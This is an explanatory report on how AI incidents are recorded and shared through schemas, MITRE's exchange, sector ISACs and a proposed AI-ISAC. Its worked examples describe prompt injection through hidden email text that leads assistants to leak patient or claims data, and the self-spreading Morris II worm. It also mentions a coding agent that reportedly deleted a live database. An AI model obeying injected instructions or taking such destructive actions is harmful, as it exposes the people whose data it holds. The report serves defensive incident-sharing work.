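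It is unclear how well this works on real attacks against AI. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed other people's work and did not measure rates of missed attacks or false alarms. They report that a newer technique, semantic consistency hashing, outperformed earlier ones in experiments, and that combining several similarity measures can improve detection of altered files, but they give no figures for either claim. Several of the techniques they recommend come from the analysis of conventional malware.

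Measuring those rates for prompts would require a large, reliably labeled collection of attacks and harmless messages. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an evaluation by HiddenLayer, an AI security company, that recommended four public collections, advised caution with two and advised against five. One of the rejected collections has 602,000 samples but no labels. In another, some messages labeled harmless may be attacks, so a detector that correctly flagged one would appear to have raised a false alarm.

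A detection rule may work better if it looks for the assistant's actions rather than the email's wording. In the hospital's case, the assistant read a message from outside and then sent patient data to an address the hospital had never used. A rule that detects this sequence would work however the attacker phrased the request. It would also flag a genuine referral to a new clinic, so the hospital would still have to set exceptions, and the rule would need a log of every action the assistant took.

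### Two proposed schemas

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues proposed a schema for recording attacks on AI systems in *Position* (December 2024), before agents like the hospital's assistant were common. They interviewed twelve industry experts, compared what the experts wanted with existing databases and model documentation, and arrived at 30 fields. They describe the schema as an ideal rather than a minimum, and any field can be left empty.

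*FLARE-AI*, from June 2026, presents an open-source reporting form of the same name. The form's designers, at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The form accepts flaws and incidents of almost any kind, including failures with no attacker. It requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the effects and the time. It can expand to 30 fields, depending on the reporter's answers.

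| Information | Bieringer and colleagues | *FLARE-AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, exact version, and weights or a link to them | System and version |
| System prompt | Separate field | None listed |
| Origin of the model | Separate fields for its data, weights and code | Left for future work |
| Attack | Type, target, root cause and evidence of intent | Attacker's resources and aims |
| Safeguards | Security measures, whether the attacker got around them, and fail-safes | None listed |
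| Reproduction | Technical details, but no field for steps | Steps, session identifier and test statistics |
| Harm | Type of harm, rules violated and effect on security | Type of harm, people affected, and severity for individuals and for society |
| Publication | No separate field | Whether, when and where the reporter plans to publish |

The hospital's own investigators could fill in most of the schema from Bieringer and colleagues, but an outside researcher would rarely know what data a model was trained on or which safeguards were in place. *FLARE-AI* suits that researcher better because it focuses on what an outsider can observe and what the developer needs in order to respond.

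Neither schema has a natural place for the hospital assistant's tools and permissions. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not handle agents. Its access field covers which people could reach the model and its data, but the hospital's problem was how much the model could reach. Only one of their twelve experts suggested recording the system prompt. With *FLARE-AI*, the hospital would probably have to describe the tools and permissions in free text, which software can't easily sort or compare.

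Separate fields don't guarantee consistent answers either. Three members of Bieringer's team used a draft to classify incidents from existing databases. They mostly agreed, but they differed over the type of harm and over whether an incident could affect other AI systems. Recipients care a great deal about whether other systems could be affected, and the team knew of no standard way to assess this.

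The example record in *FLARE-AI* has a related problem. It describes a researcher who extracted part of the inner workings of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but the field for the affected system lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. Anyone who searched that field for ada or babbage would miss the report.

Forms also differ greatly in length. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE's). Security researchers said long forms would discourage reports, while the organizations that receive reports wanted more detail. Developers said a model's name is often too vague. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, an API or another company's product. *FLARE-AI*'s compromise was to show people only the questions relevant to their case. It has not yet measured whether this produces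 more or better reports.

*FLARE-AI* can convert its reports for several vulnerability databases and coordinating bodies, but its list of conversions does not include STIX. A hospital would need another converter to send the same report through an ISAC's TAXII server. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the system's release on July 1. It was then still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

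### Why an attack may not work twice

If a second hospital receives the record, emails the hidden line to its own assistant, and nothing happens, the assistant may still be vulnerable. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may follow an instruction on one run and not on the next. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The second hospital would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that attack succeed at least once.

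A useful record says how many times an attack was tried and how many times it succeeded. A recipient who knows that it worked in 3 of 30 runs can plan enough attempts to reproduce it, but one who is told only that it works might give up after a single try. The count also matters when testing a fix, because a few failed attacks are weak evidence that the fix works.

The model may also have changed since the attack. Developers update the models they host, and *FLARE-AI* notes that users often can't see which version they are using and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer has fixed it. If the attack fails when the second hospital tests it, the weakness could be gone, or the new version could still be vulnerable to slightly different wording. Without the exact model version and the date of the original attack, the hospital can't tell whether it is testing the same model.

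If an assistant picked up malicious instructions from a web page, the victim needs to save a copy of the page at once, because the attacker can delete it or show something harmless to later visitors. Emails last longer, but forwarding one or copying its text may remove the formatting that hid the instructions. The analyst should keep both the original file and the text the model received.

Sharing that file is itself risky, because a recipient may use an AI tool to summarize incoming reports, and the tool might follow the malicious instructions. STIX's Artifact object can hold the file in encrypted form, so the tool can't read the instructions until an analyst decrypts them. The record should leave out some evidence entirely, such as sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess or send even when reporting a fault in an image generator. *FLARE-AI* blocks such reports at the start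 and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

Companies may be reluctant to disclose everything a recipient would need. Bieringer and colleagues point out that full reproduction can conflict with protecting a proprietary model. They suggest citing an exact version without releasing the weights, or using a trusted third party as an intermediary. The hospital doesn't own the model, so its main concerns would be the system prompt and the patient data. It could write a shorter prompt, confirm the attack still succeeds with it, and replace the real patients with fictitious ones.

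To test its own system, a recipient would ideally have:

- the original email, file or web page, and the text the model received from it
- the model's exact version and settings, how the organization accessed it, and the date
- the system prompt and the user's request, or shorter versions with which the attack still works
- the tools the assistant had, what each could reach, and which actions needed a person's approval
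- a log of the assistant's actions in order, including what it sent to each tool and what came back
- the safeguards in place, and whether each one missed the attack, failed to stop it or was switched off
- the number of attempts and successes, with a definition of success
- fictitious data that can stand in for anything confidential
- any change that stopped the attack, and how many times the victim repeated the attack afterward

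The second hospital can then rebuild the attack on an isolated copy of its own assistant. If the attack fails, the hospital can give the copy the first hospital's permissions one at a time to find out which of its own limits stopped the attack. It should also try several rewordings of the hidden line.

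## How MITRE's AI Incident Sharing exchange works

The second hospital can run these tests only if it receives the record, and the first hospital will be more willing to send it if nobody learns whose patients it concerns. MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing exchange in 2024 to handle such reports. An organization submits an account of an attack or accident, and the exchange shares an anonymized version with other organizations that MITRE trusts.

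Public databases are a poor substitute for the exchange. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor et al., 2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws and found that most rely on press articles rather than first-hand reports. Journalists rarely see an assistant's system prompt or the list of tools it could use. Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, said in IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* that companies need data from outside their own organizations to decide which risks to deal with first.

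The exchange came out of the Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started on June 11, 2024. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) listed better incident sharing among the project's aims and asked companies to contribute data. MITRE's ATLAS fact sheet (MITRE, 2023) had already mentioned building up protected or anonymized reporting alongside the public case studies. The first version of the exchange's website opened in September 2024, and MITRE announced it on October 2.

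### From submission to recipients

Anyone, member or not, can submit an incident through the exchange's public website. Colter and colleagues say useful reports cover the affected AI components and wider system, the users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. They based the format on a STIX 2.1 bundle, so the hospital's analyst could reuse much of her existing record.

Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE required few fields to make reporting easier. Most of the form's 53 fields are presumably optional. A busy security team can therefore file a report quickly, but a report with only the required fields may not give recipients enough information to test their own systems. Bieringer and colleagues say their scheme covers a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures in more detail than MITRE's. At the hospital, the security measure was a filter that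 scanned only visible text, which another hospital would want to know.

Liaghati and Baker (2024) described the next steps in slides they presented that December. (Jon Baker directs the Center.) MITRE receives the incident under a data-sharing agreement and stores it in a protected database. The slides don't give the agreement's terms. The hospital's lawyers would probably ask who at MITRE can read the original, how long MITRE keeps it, and whether any government agency MITRE works for could obtain it.

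MITRE can then anonymize the data and share it with what it calls a trusted community. Recipients of the hospital's report might learn that a healthcare provider's scheduling assistant followed instructions hidden in an email and sent out a patient list. They might also learn which address received the list, but they wouldn't learn which provider it was.

The slides do not mention checking reports for accuracy. MITRE's staff may well do this, because a site open to anyone will attract some mistaken reports and perhaps some invented ones. Even an honest victim can get the cause wrong. If the hospital blamed the model when the real problem was the assistant's permission to email strangers, other hospitals might switch models and remain exposed.

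The last step is to combine many reports. Liaghati and Baker describe dashboards that would display totals and trends, but they label the one they show a "notional" concept, so in December 2024 it was not yet a working service. A hospital could use such a dashboard to see patterns that no single report shows. For example, if 30 of 50 reports involved assistants that could email anyone without approval, the hospital might restrict that permission before spending money on a better prompt filter. It could not conclude that 60% of all AI incidents have this cause, because the 50 reports would come only from organizations that noticed an incident and chose to report it.

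### Who can join

MITRE's announcement of the exchange says that an organization that submits an incident "will be considered for membership in the trusted community of data receivers" (MITRE, 2024). IT Brew's article says submitters get membership in exchange for their information, which is a stronger promise than MITRE made. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project* says only that submitters will be considered. The hospital would therefore have to submit its report without knowing whether it would ever receive anyone else's.

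MITRE promises only to consider each submitter for membership, so it can still refuse. If submitting an incident guaranteed membership, an attacker could set up a company, submit a plausible incident and read about the methods that were working against everybody else. MITRE doesn't say in the announcement how it decides, or whether an organization can join without submitting anything. The announcement refers only to the submitter's organization, so it's also unclear what happens to an independent researcher.

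While testing the submission system, Liaghati and Baker invited organizations to submit successful red-team exercises as well as real incidents, so a company that has never knowingly suffered an AI incident may still be able to contribute. For example, a bank could report that its own staff had tricked its assistant into revealing account data, which would be less embarrassing than reporting a theft.

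MITRE has not published a list of the exchange's members. The best guide to who was involved at the start is the list of Secure AI partners, which had changed considerably by April 2026, when the phase of work that Cunningham and Dotter describe ended.

| Type of partner | October 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered | The same three, Lloyds, National Australia Bank |
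| Hospitals | HCA Healthcare | HCA Healthcare |
| Security firms | AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology, telecoms, industry and consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft, Verizon Business | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Siemens, Sopra Steria, Verizon Business |
| Bodies with their own members | FS-ISAC, Cloud Security Alliance | None |

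The banks and HCA Healthcare are the most valuable kind of partner for an incident exchange because they run AI systems on sensitive data and would see attacks on those systems first-hand. Security firms see attacks on many customers, but their contracts may limit what they can share.

FS-ISAC, the information-sharing center for the financial sector, could in principle have passed warnings to far more banks than the three on the first list. It is not on the second list, but that list names only the contributors MITRE thanked for that phase, so FS-ISAC may still belong to the exchange.

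Microsoft appears in both columns, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in neither. When a weakness is in the model itself, often only the model's developer can change it. If the developer isn't among the recipients, the victim has to report the problem to the developer separately.

### The comparison with CVE and ASIAS

MITRE presents the exchange as a continuation of its existing work. Its announcement cites CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities that MITRE operates for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and ASIAS, which collects aviation safety data to help find hazards and prevent accidents.

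The comparison mainly supports trusting MITRE as an intermediary. A bank may not want to describe its weaknesses to a rival or to a vendor that will try to sell it something, and MITRE is neither. CVE also shows the value of having one body keep the records, because a single number for each flaw lets two companies tell that they are discussing the same one. Staff at an exchange that collects many reports could similarly notice that three hospitals have described the same attack in different words.

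In other respects the exchange has little in common with CVE, which is a public list of flaws that are already known. The hospital would prefer to keep its incident private, and much of its report's value is in details of the hospital's own setup. ASIAS is the closer model because it also depends on organizations sharing sensitive information about their own operations. Colter and colleagues call the exchange a "safe space" for reports about AI because it handles this kind of information.

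MITRE's record with these programs is a reason to think it can run an exchange competently, but companies may still not use this one. Airlines and software vendors had reasons to cooperate that may not apply to a company whose chatbot has leaked data.

### Attacks, accidents and exercises

According to the announcement, the exchange accepts reports about "attacks or accidents that involved AI-enabled systems." On its face, this covers both the attack on the hospital and the coding agent on Replit that reportedly deleted a live database. The exchange's scope is therefore much wider than that of ATLAS, where every entry must involve an adversary. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) confirmed the broader scope the following May by referring to both attacks and failures.

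The exchange's scope could be wider still. Colter and colleagues describe it as a place for "AI assurance" incidents, and Liaghati and Baker break assurance down into seven qualities, including security, fairness and reliability. On that reading, a hospital could report that its assistant consistently gave later appointments to patients who wrote in poor English. But the examples in the slides are all attacks, and STIX was designed to describe threats. A report about unfair scheduling would have no attacker, no indicator and probably no ATLAS technique. The security teams who receive most of these reports also might not be the right people to act on it.

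Attacks carried out with AI don't fit the reporting form as well. A phishing email written with a chatbot involves an AI system, but the victim may not own any AI and would have nothing to enter under the affected system. The slides concentrate on the security of AI systems and treat attackers' use of AI as a separate subject.

Exercises need clear labels if they are to sit in the same database as real incidents. Liaghati and Baker's slides, for example, label ShadowRay an incident and Morris II an exercise. In ShadowRay, attackers hijacked clusters of machines running AI workloads. Morris II is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, starting with a malicious prompt in an email. When an email assistant retrieves that email while drafting an automatic reply, the prompt can make it leak personal data and copy the prompt into the reply. The recipient's assistant may then do the same. Morris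 II is a good reason to check an email assistant's defenses, but a dashboard that counted it together with ShadowRay would exaggerate how often criminals attack AI systems.

### Confidential reports and public case studies

A public ATLAS case study can name the victim and describe exactly what happened. Liaghati and Baker summarize one in which two people in China bought photographs of faces on the black market and turned them into crude videos of moving heads. They customized a cheap phone to feed these videos to a facial recognition system instead of live camera footage, and registered accounts with the tax system in Shanghai. They then sent invoices from a fake company and stole $77 million. According to MITRE, somebody submitted this attack to ATLAS as a case study.

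The exchange is for incidents that victims don't want to publish in the public ATLAS catalog, but it could still improve that catalog. If several confidential reports described an unfamiliar technique, MITRE could add it to ATLAS without mentioning the victims. It could also recommend a defense that had worked for one of them. Sundar's 2024 plan for Secure AI included describing new mitigations based on documented incidents, which suggests that MITRE wanted to use incident reports this way.

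Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. In its notes on the September 2025 release of ATLAS, MITRE credits a new case study to a user's submission but doesn't say how the submission arrived. It could have come through the ATLAS website, which takes public case studies directly.

Confidential reports could also correct the maturity ratings in ATLAS. If a bank told the exchange that thieves had used a technique ATLAS lists only as "demonstrated," MITRE could warn all readers by changing the rating to "realized." But without a public case study to support the change, readers would have to take MITRE's word for it, and some might try to guess which company had been robbed.

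### What MITRE has reported since the launch

In May 2025 Sundar set out four goals for the next year of Secure AI, including faster sharing of anonymized reports. Cunningham and Dotter summarized the results a year later.

| Goal in May 2025 | Results reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS | Counts of new techniques, mitigations and case studies |
| Speed up the sharing of anonymized information about attacks and failures | New forms for submissions to ATLAS and a faster way to analyze major events, but no count of incidents shared |
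| Produce vulnerability reports that others can verify and reproduce | None mentioned |
| Rehearse attacks on AI systems | Guidance, outlines of attack scenarios and initial code |

The entries beside the second goal mostly concern public information. The new forms are for material that people want included in ATLAS, and the OpenClaw investigation used attacks that researchers had already published. Neither helps the hospital, which wants to warn others without identifying itself.

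MITRE does not appear to have published any later figures for how many incidents or members the exchange has, or how long it takes to pass on a report. Bieringer and colleagues' comparison of databases, updated to July 2026, includes two of MITRE's public collections but not the exchange. One of the two, the AI Risk Database, covers flaws in publicly available models and has more than 2,000 entries. The figure of more than 150 organizations in Liaghati and Baker's slides refers to those engaged with ATLAS, not to members of the exchange.

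It is also unclear whether the exchange's website still accepts reports. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI* page lists incident sharing as part of the project and includes a request for organizations to contribute data, but it is undated.

This doesn't mean the exchange has failed. The May 2026 summary is a short blog post about the whole project, and it also omits the work on vulnerability reports. Members could be receiving useful warnings that they have agreed not to discuss. But confidentiality doesn't fully explain the lack of figures, since MITRE could publish how many reports it passes on each year without revealing who sent them.

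## How sector ISACs work and what they do about AI

The hospital could also report the attack to Health-ISAC, which is older than MITRE's exchange and circulates warnings among health organizations. TechRadar's *Making the case for a unified threat intelligence model* counts nearly 30 such sector bodies in the National Council of ISACs. They already have members, analysts and alert systems, so they could spread news of AI incidents without a new organization. There is little public evidence of how often they do.

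### Origins in a 1998 directive

In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting banking, power, telecommunications and other essential systems from attack. A white paper by the Clinton Administration (1998) outlined an information sharing and analysis center. Companies would send reports to the center, which would remove sensitive details and pass the results to industry and to a warning center at the FBI. The companies would design the center, and it would not regulate anyone or enforce the law. The administration suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model, since the new center could also keep statistics and historical records.

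The white paper describes one center that would work both within and among sectors, but companies built a separate one for each sector. The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. IT-ISAC became the fourth in January 2001, when 19 technology companies formed it, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001).

### Who joins and who pays

FS-ISAC admits banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers. Under its 2022 *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC vets each applicant and keeps regulators out of the members' channels, except for authorized staff who need the information to protect their own networks. A bank can therefore describe a weakness there without its supervisor reading about it. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators.

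Members pay according to their industry and size, and larger members get more for their money. These are some of the 2025 benefits that FS-ISAC lists for three of its nine tiers:

| Benefit | Tier 8 (smallest) | Tier 5 | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins for the alert system | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Automated feed of indicators | No | At extra cost | Yes |
| Regional threat calls, twice a month | No | Yes | Yes |
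| May join the committee that sets the threat level | No | No | Yes |

Health-ISAC gives every member the same benefits and charges by annual revenue, from $2,400 for organizations below $100 million to $95,000 for those at $100 billion or more. Large members pay far less relative to their revenue. A hospital with $50 million in revenue would pay $48 per million, while a company with $100 billion would pay about 95 cents per million. Nonprofits and medical schools have special rates, so some hospitals probably pay less than the standard fee.

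The Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs the Multi-State ISAC for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US. Federal money helped fund it for years, as CIS's *Threat Integration* explains, but since June 23, 2025, governments have had to pay to belong. A notice in CIS's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026) confirms the change and tells readers to disregard any mention of free services, but it gives no prices or membership numbers. The fee could drive out small towns, which have few security staff of their own. Those towns would then stop receiving the center's warnings and sending it reports.

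### From a member's report to an alert

The insurer from the first example could join FS-ISAC. Its analyst could submit her report about the email with white text through the center's alert system (SHARE), send it to the center's intelligence office, or post it to a members' email list.

If she uses SHARE, software confirms who sent the report, extracts indicators such as the address of the server that received the claims, and looks them up in earlier reports and subscription databases. An FS-ISAC analyst also assesses the report before an alert goes out. Staff process reports by hand if they arrive by another route.

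The alert describes the threat and its severity, and recommends a response. It names the insurer only if the insurer has explicitly agreed. FS-ISAC then sends the alert to groups of members, which it can define by location, membership tier or shared interest. A label on the alert shows how widely members may share it.

These checks work better for the server's address than for the rest of the attack. A database may show that criminals have used the address before, but it can't show whether the hidden line would fool another company's assistant. FS-ISAC's analysts would have to work that out themselves, probably with more details from the insurer, and the rules only require them to look up technical data, not to reproduce an attack.

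An AI failure that involves no attacker might not fit the ISAC reporting system. FS-ISAC asks members to report cyber and fraud incidents, physical events that threaten their operations, unpublished vulnerabilities, and lessons from past incidents. An insurer whose AI agent had deleted its claims database would have to interpret one of those categories broadly to report the failure.

Other centers follow similar steps. Under the *CI ISAC Info Sharing Guidelines* (2024), members of CI-ISAC, an Australian center, leave personal data and confidential company information out of the reports they submit. Staff then validate each report, add context and send it to everyone. Leaving out personal data takes more work when the evidence is a log of an AI assistant's conversations, because customers' details may appear anywhere in it.

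Most sharing is routine. A member's software can collect indicators and vulnerability notices from FS-ISAC's automated feed, and its staff can read the alerts in SHARE when they have time. During a major incident, FS-ISAC can contact members directly and hold a crisis call. US community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical notices and not use the members' platforms.

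The attack on the insurer would probably count as routine, because it affected one company, which could keep operating. Those small banks might therefore never hear of it, even if they had bought the same assistant. A flaw in a model that half the sector used would be more likely to warrant an urgent notice.

### AI tools for sorting and writing alerts

ISACs are also considering AI for their own work. At a security conference in March 2026, leaders of three centers agreed that automation could lower the quality of what they send out (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, was the most positive. Her center was exploring whether AI could speed up its alerts and help gather public information for its daily reports.

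Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center was the most skeptical. She worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody," the record of where information came from and who handled it. For example, if a summary didn't mention that only a single unconfirmed report had called an address hostile, members might block a legitimate service and trust the next alert less. She had seen no product on the market that people trusted for this work.

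The panel doesn't seem to have discussed the risk that a sorting tool will follow a malicious prompt quoted in a report. The damage could be worse at an ISAC than at a single company, because the tool might have access to confidential submissions from many members. A center could limit the damage by preventing the tool from sending anything out.

### Guidance about AI and data about AI incidents

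FS-ISAC has published a lot of advice on AI. Its AI Risk Working Group, made up of specialists from financial firms, started with six papers on using AI securely and countering the risks it brings, according to American Banker's *Banks unite to tackle AI risks with cybersecurity guidance*. In March 2025 the group added a paper on the difficulties of introducing generative AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases guidance for implementing AI solutions* (2025).

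In 2026, the center focused on attackers. In April, FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) warned that the most advanced AI models could find software flaws and chain them into working attacks. The center later revised this advice with lessons from members who had access to such models. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* tells firms to assume that attackers are already exploiting a flaw or soon will be, and to fix it within hours or days rather than weeks.

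The update also covers firms' own AI agents. It recommends that the model hold no passwords and take no action directly. Other software should check and carry out each action, and a person should approve any that reach outside the company. With these safeguards, the insurer's assistant might still have obeyed the hidden line, but its request to load an image from an unknown server would have had to pass the checks.

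Health-ISAC published a paper on AI suppliers in July 2026. The paper urges health organizations to demand more openness from vendors about their models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*. That could help the hospital find out which model and version its assistant used, details it would need for a useful incident report. CIS advises governments on securing AI agents against prompt injection and unintended autonomous behavior.

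Specialists could write most of this guidance without seeing any member's incident reports. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes the clearest claim that an ISAC exchanges information about AI threats. It says the center does so frequently, through its technical committee, special interest groups and dedicated forums, but gives no figures or examples. IT-ISAC was arguing that the US didn't need a separate ISAC for AI, so it had a reason to emphasize its existing work. The paper also calls AI "one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal," which suggests that the center's members mainly discuss attacks carried out with AI.

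The other centers have published even less about exchange. Health-ISAC's *Annual Threat Report* (2026) points to a rise in AI-driven attacks, and the center sent more than 1,200 targeted warnings in 2025, but its public summary doesn't show how many involved AI. In an updated advisory, FS-ISAC asks members to share what they learn about AI-enabled attack techniques, model capabilities, and attackers' use of AI. The request isn't evidence that anyone responded, and it doesn't mention attacks on members' own AI systems or failures without an attacker. FS-ISAC's membership material describes several kinds of exercise, from group discussions to hands-on technical drills, but none specifically about AI.

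None of these centers appears to have published a count of the AI incidents its members have reported, or an example of an alert about one. Such alerts may exist without being public, since members normally have to keep them confidential. But a center can publish a total without exposing anyone, as Health-ISAC did with its figure of 1,200, and a separate figure for AI would be no more revealing.

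The US government seems to want more reports of AI-powered attacks from critical sectors than it gets. On November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage such reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

The Bank of England set up a group for large financial firms in July 2026. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes the group as a place for firms to compare their experience of using advanced AI for cyber defense. Unlike in FS-ISAC's member channels, regulators take part, so a bank might be less willing to describe its own failures there, although the forum's stated subject is defense rather than incidents.

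### Where a sector center helps and where it doesn't

Members of a sector ISAC often know one another, answer to the same regulators and buy the same products. A bank that receives an insurer's alert may use the same claims software, and its lawyers will know the same rules on customer data. A supplier with many customers in finance can use FS-ISAC to reach the whole sector at once during an incident.

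Familiarity also makes members more willing to help. Anderson told the conference about hackers linked to Iran who attacked US banks in 2012 and accidentally knocked a small Midwestern bank offline because it shared a name with a large one. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it reopen. She also recalled that banks were at first reluctant to attach their names to what they shared, but shared more once they could see who else was sharing. FS-ISAC's practice of removing names protects the sender but may weaken this effect.

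AI fits less neatly into sectors, because a bank, a hospital and a city government may all use the same model. Suppose one hidden instruction works against the model at eight organizations: two banks, two hospitals, two retailers and two cities. Each sector's ISAC would receive at most two reports, and its analysts might reasonably blame how those two members had set up their assistants. Someone who saw all eight reports would be more likely to suspect the model.

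The model's developer may not see any of them. FS-ISAC limits full membership to the financial sector and certain suppliers, and security vendors that join as affiliates can't use SHARE or the members' chat system. FS-ISAC has direct channels to some major suppliers, including Google Cloud, and Google also develops AI models. However, FS-ISAC describes this program as one for suppliers that serve the whole sector, and doesn't say whether it covers faults in their models. Under the default label, a bank could pass the insurer's alert to its own AI vendor if the vendor had agreed to keep it confidential and needed it to protect the bank.

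FS-ISAC's competition rules also forbid staff and members from recommending a coordinated boycott or adoption of any product. If one model proved much easier to trick than its rivals, FS-ISAC could describe the attack and suggest defenses, but each bank would have to decide for itself whether to switch.

Small members mostly receive information rather than share it. Those in FS-ISAC's bottom two tiers can't get the automated feed or join the regional calls, and some institutions see only critical notices. Health-ISAC narrows this gap by giving all members the same benefits, but a clinic without security staff may still be unable to act on a technical alert or notice an AI attack worth reporting. Lindemoen said large companies almost had a duty to help smaller teams. They could, for example, share tested settings for a common AI assistant, which a clinic could copy without analyzing the attack.

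### Passing warnings between sectors

ISACs can make up for some of these limits by sharing information with one another. IT-ISAC calls the sharing through the National Council of ISACs "robust," although it gives no figures here either. Anderson, who also chairs the council, said in March 2026 that it was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The group would share advice on using AI responsibly, so it might not handle incident reports.

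Company executives have a separate route to ISACs through the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large companies. In November 2026 it added chief executives from six more sectors, including healthcare. The alliance maintains a two-way channel with ISACs, according to its own announcement in Business News This Week, *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. It also published advice on preparing for more AI-driven attacks, but gave no details of what passes through the channel.

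Confidentiality rules can keep a warning from reaching other sectors. If an FS-ISAC member doesn't choose a label for its report, the default restricts the information to members and to contractors who need it to protect a member. The hospital would therefore receive the insurer's alert only if the insurer chose a less restrictive label and someone at FS-ISAC realized that hospitals use similar assistants.

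## The proposed AI-ISAC and the US government's channels

A center that covered AI in every sector could pass the insurer's alert to the hospital. The Trump administration proposed one, the AI-ISAC, in July 2025, but the center does not appear to have opened. The administration's main new channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, handles flaws that AI tools find in software rather than alerts like the insurer's.

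### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes the AI-ISAC in one sentence. The center would promote the sharing of AI security threat information across critical infrastructure sectors, such as finance, water and healthcare. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president.

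The sentence gives no membership rules, budget or deadline, and doesn't specify which threats the center would cover. The plan introduces the idea by discussing both attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data.

The plan addresses AI systems that fail without an attacker separately, under incident response. It recommends that standards for response teams cover AI, and that security chiefs at federal agencies consult their chief AI officers when responding to an incident. These measures could help an agency whose coding agent had deleted a database, but they would not help anyone else learn what had gone wrong.

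Government leadership would depart from the 1998 model, in which companies designed and ran their own centers. Banks can keep their reports to FS-ISAC from their supervisors, so they would want to know which agencies could read a report to a center led by DHS.

### Where the proposal stands

The fullest public account of the plans came from Nick Andersen of CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, on February 3, 2026. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was still moving through the government. He knew of no timeline. Officials were discussing with companies how to divide leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating private groups' existing work.

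Cybersecurity Dive reported from the same event that Andersen also wanted to avoid a design so unsatisfactory that the industry would later set up a parallel group. This is a risk because AI developers can exchange warnings among themselves without waiting for DHS.

The AI-ISAC seems not to have launched as of mid-November 2026, more than a year after the plan came out. A policy paper from June 2026 still recommended that DHS establish the center. Andersen, the proposal's main public spokesman, was CISA's acting director by August, according to an analysis by the law firm Wiley on Mondaq, but there was still no sign of an opening date.

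In October President Trump announced another body with some of the same work, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA was missing from the announcement and still absent from public discussion of the task force a month later, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be involved privately, but if it isn't, the people planning the AI-ISAC and the people advising the president on AI could design separate channels.

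### Who holds the information, and who needs it

The proposal's supporters don't agree on who should belong to the center. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a center for the AI industry, whose members would compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert everyone else. But the plan's sentence about the center refers only to critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not officially one of them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urged the government to make that designation, with CISA as the lead agency.

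Others want a different arrangement. IT-ISAC would leave the work to existing ISACs. The June policy paper *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends an AI-ISAC in which national security agencies would exchange intelligence with frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center, where analysts from several organizations would combine what they know. This center could handle classified information.

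These proposals are easier to compare by looking at particular events and asking who would have the information and who would need it.

| Event | Who has the information | Who needs it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals send phishing emails written with AI | The companies that receive them | Other likely targets, often in the same sector | Existing ISACs |
| Hidden text makes an insurer's assistant leak claims | The insurer | Any company with a similar assistant, and the model's developer | An AI-ISAC open to all sectors and to developers |
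| A foreign intelligence service poisons a model's training data | The developer, and perhaps a US intelligence agency | Each other at first, then the model's users | Banerjee and Aarne's AI-ISAC |
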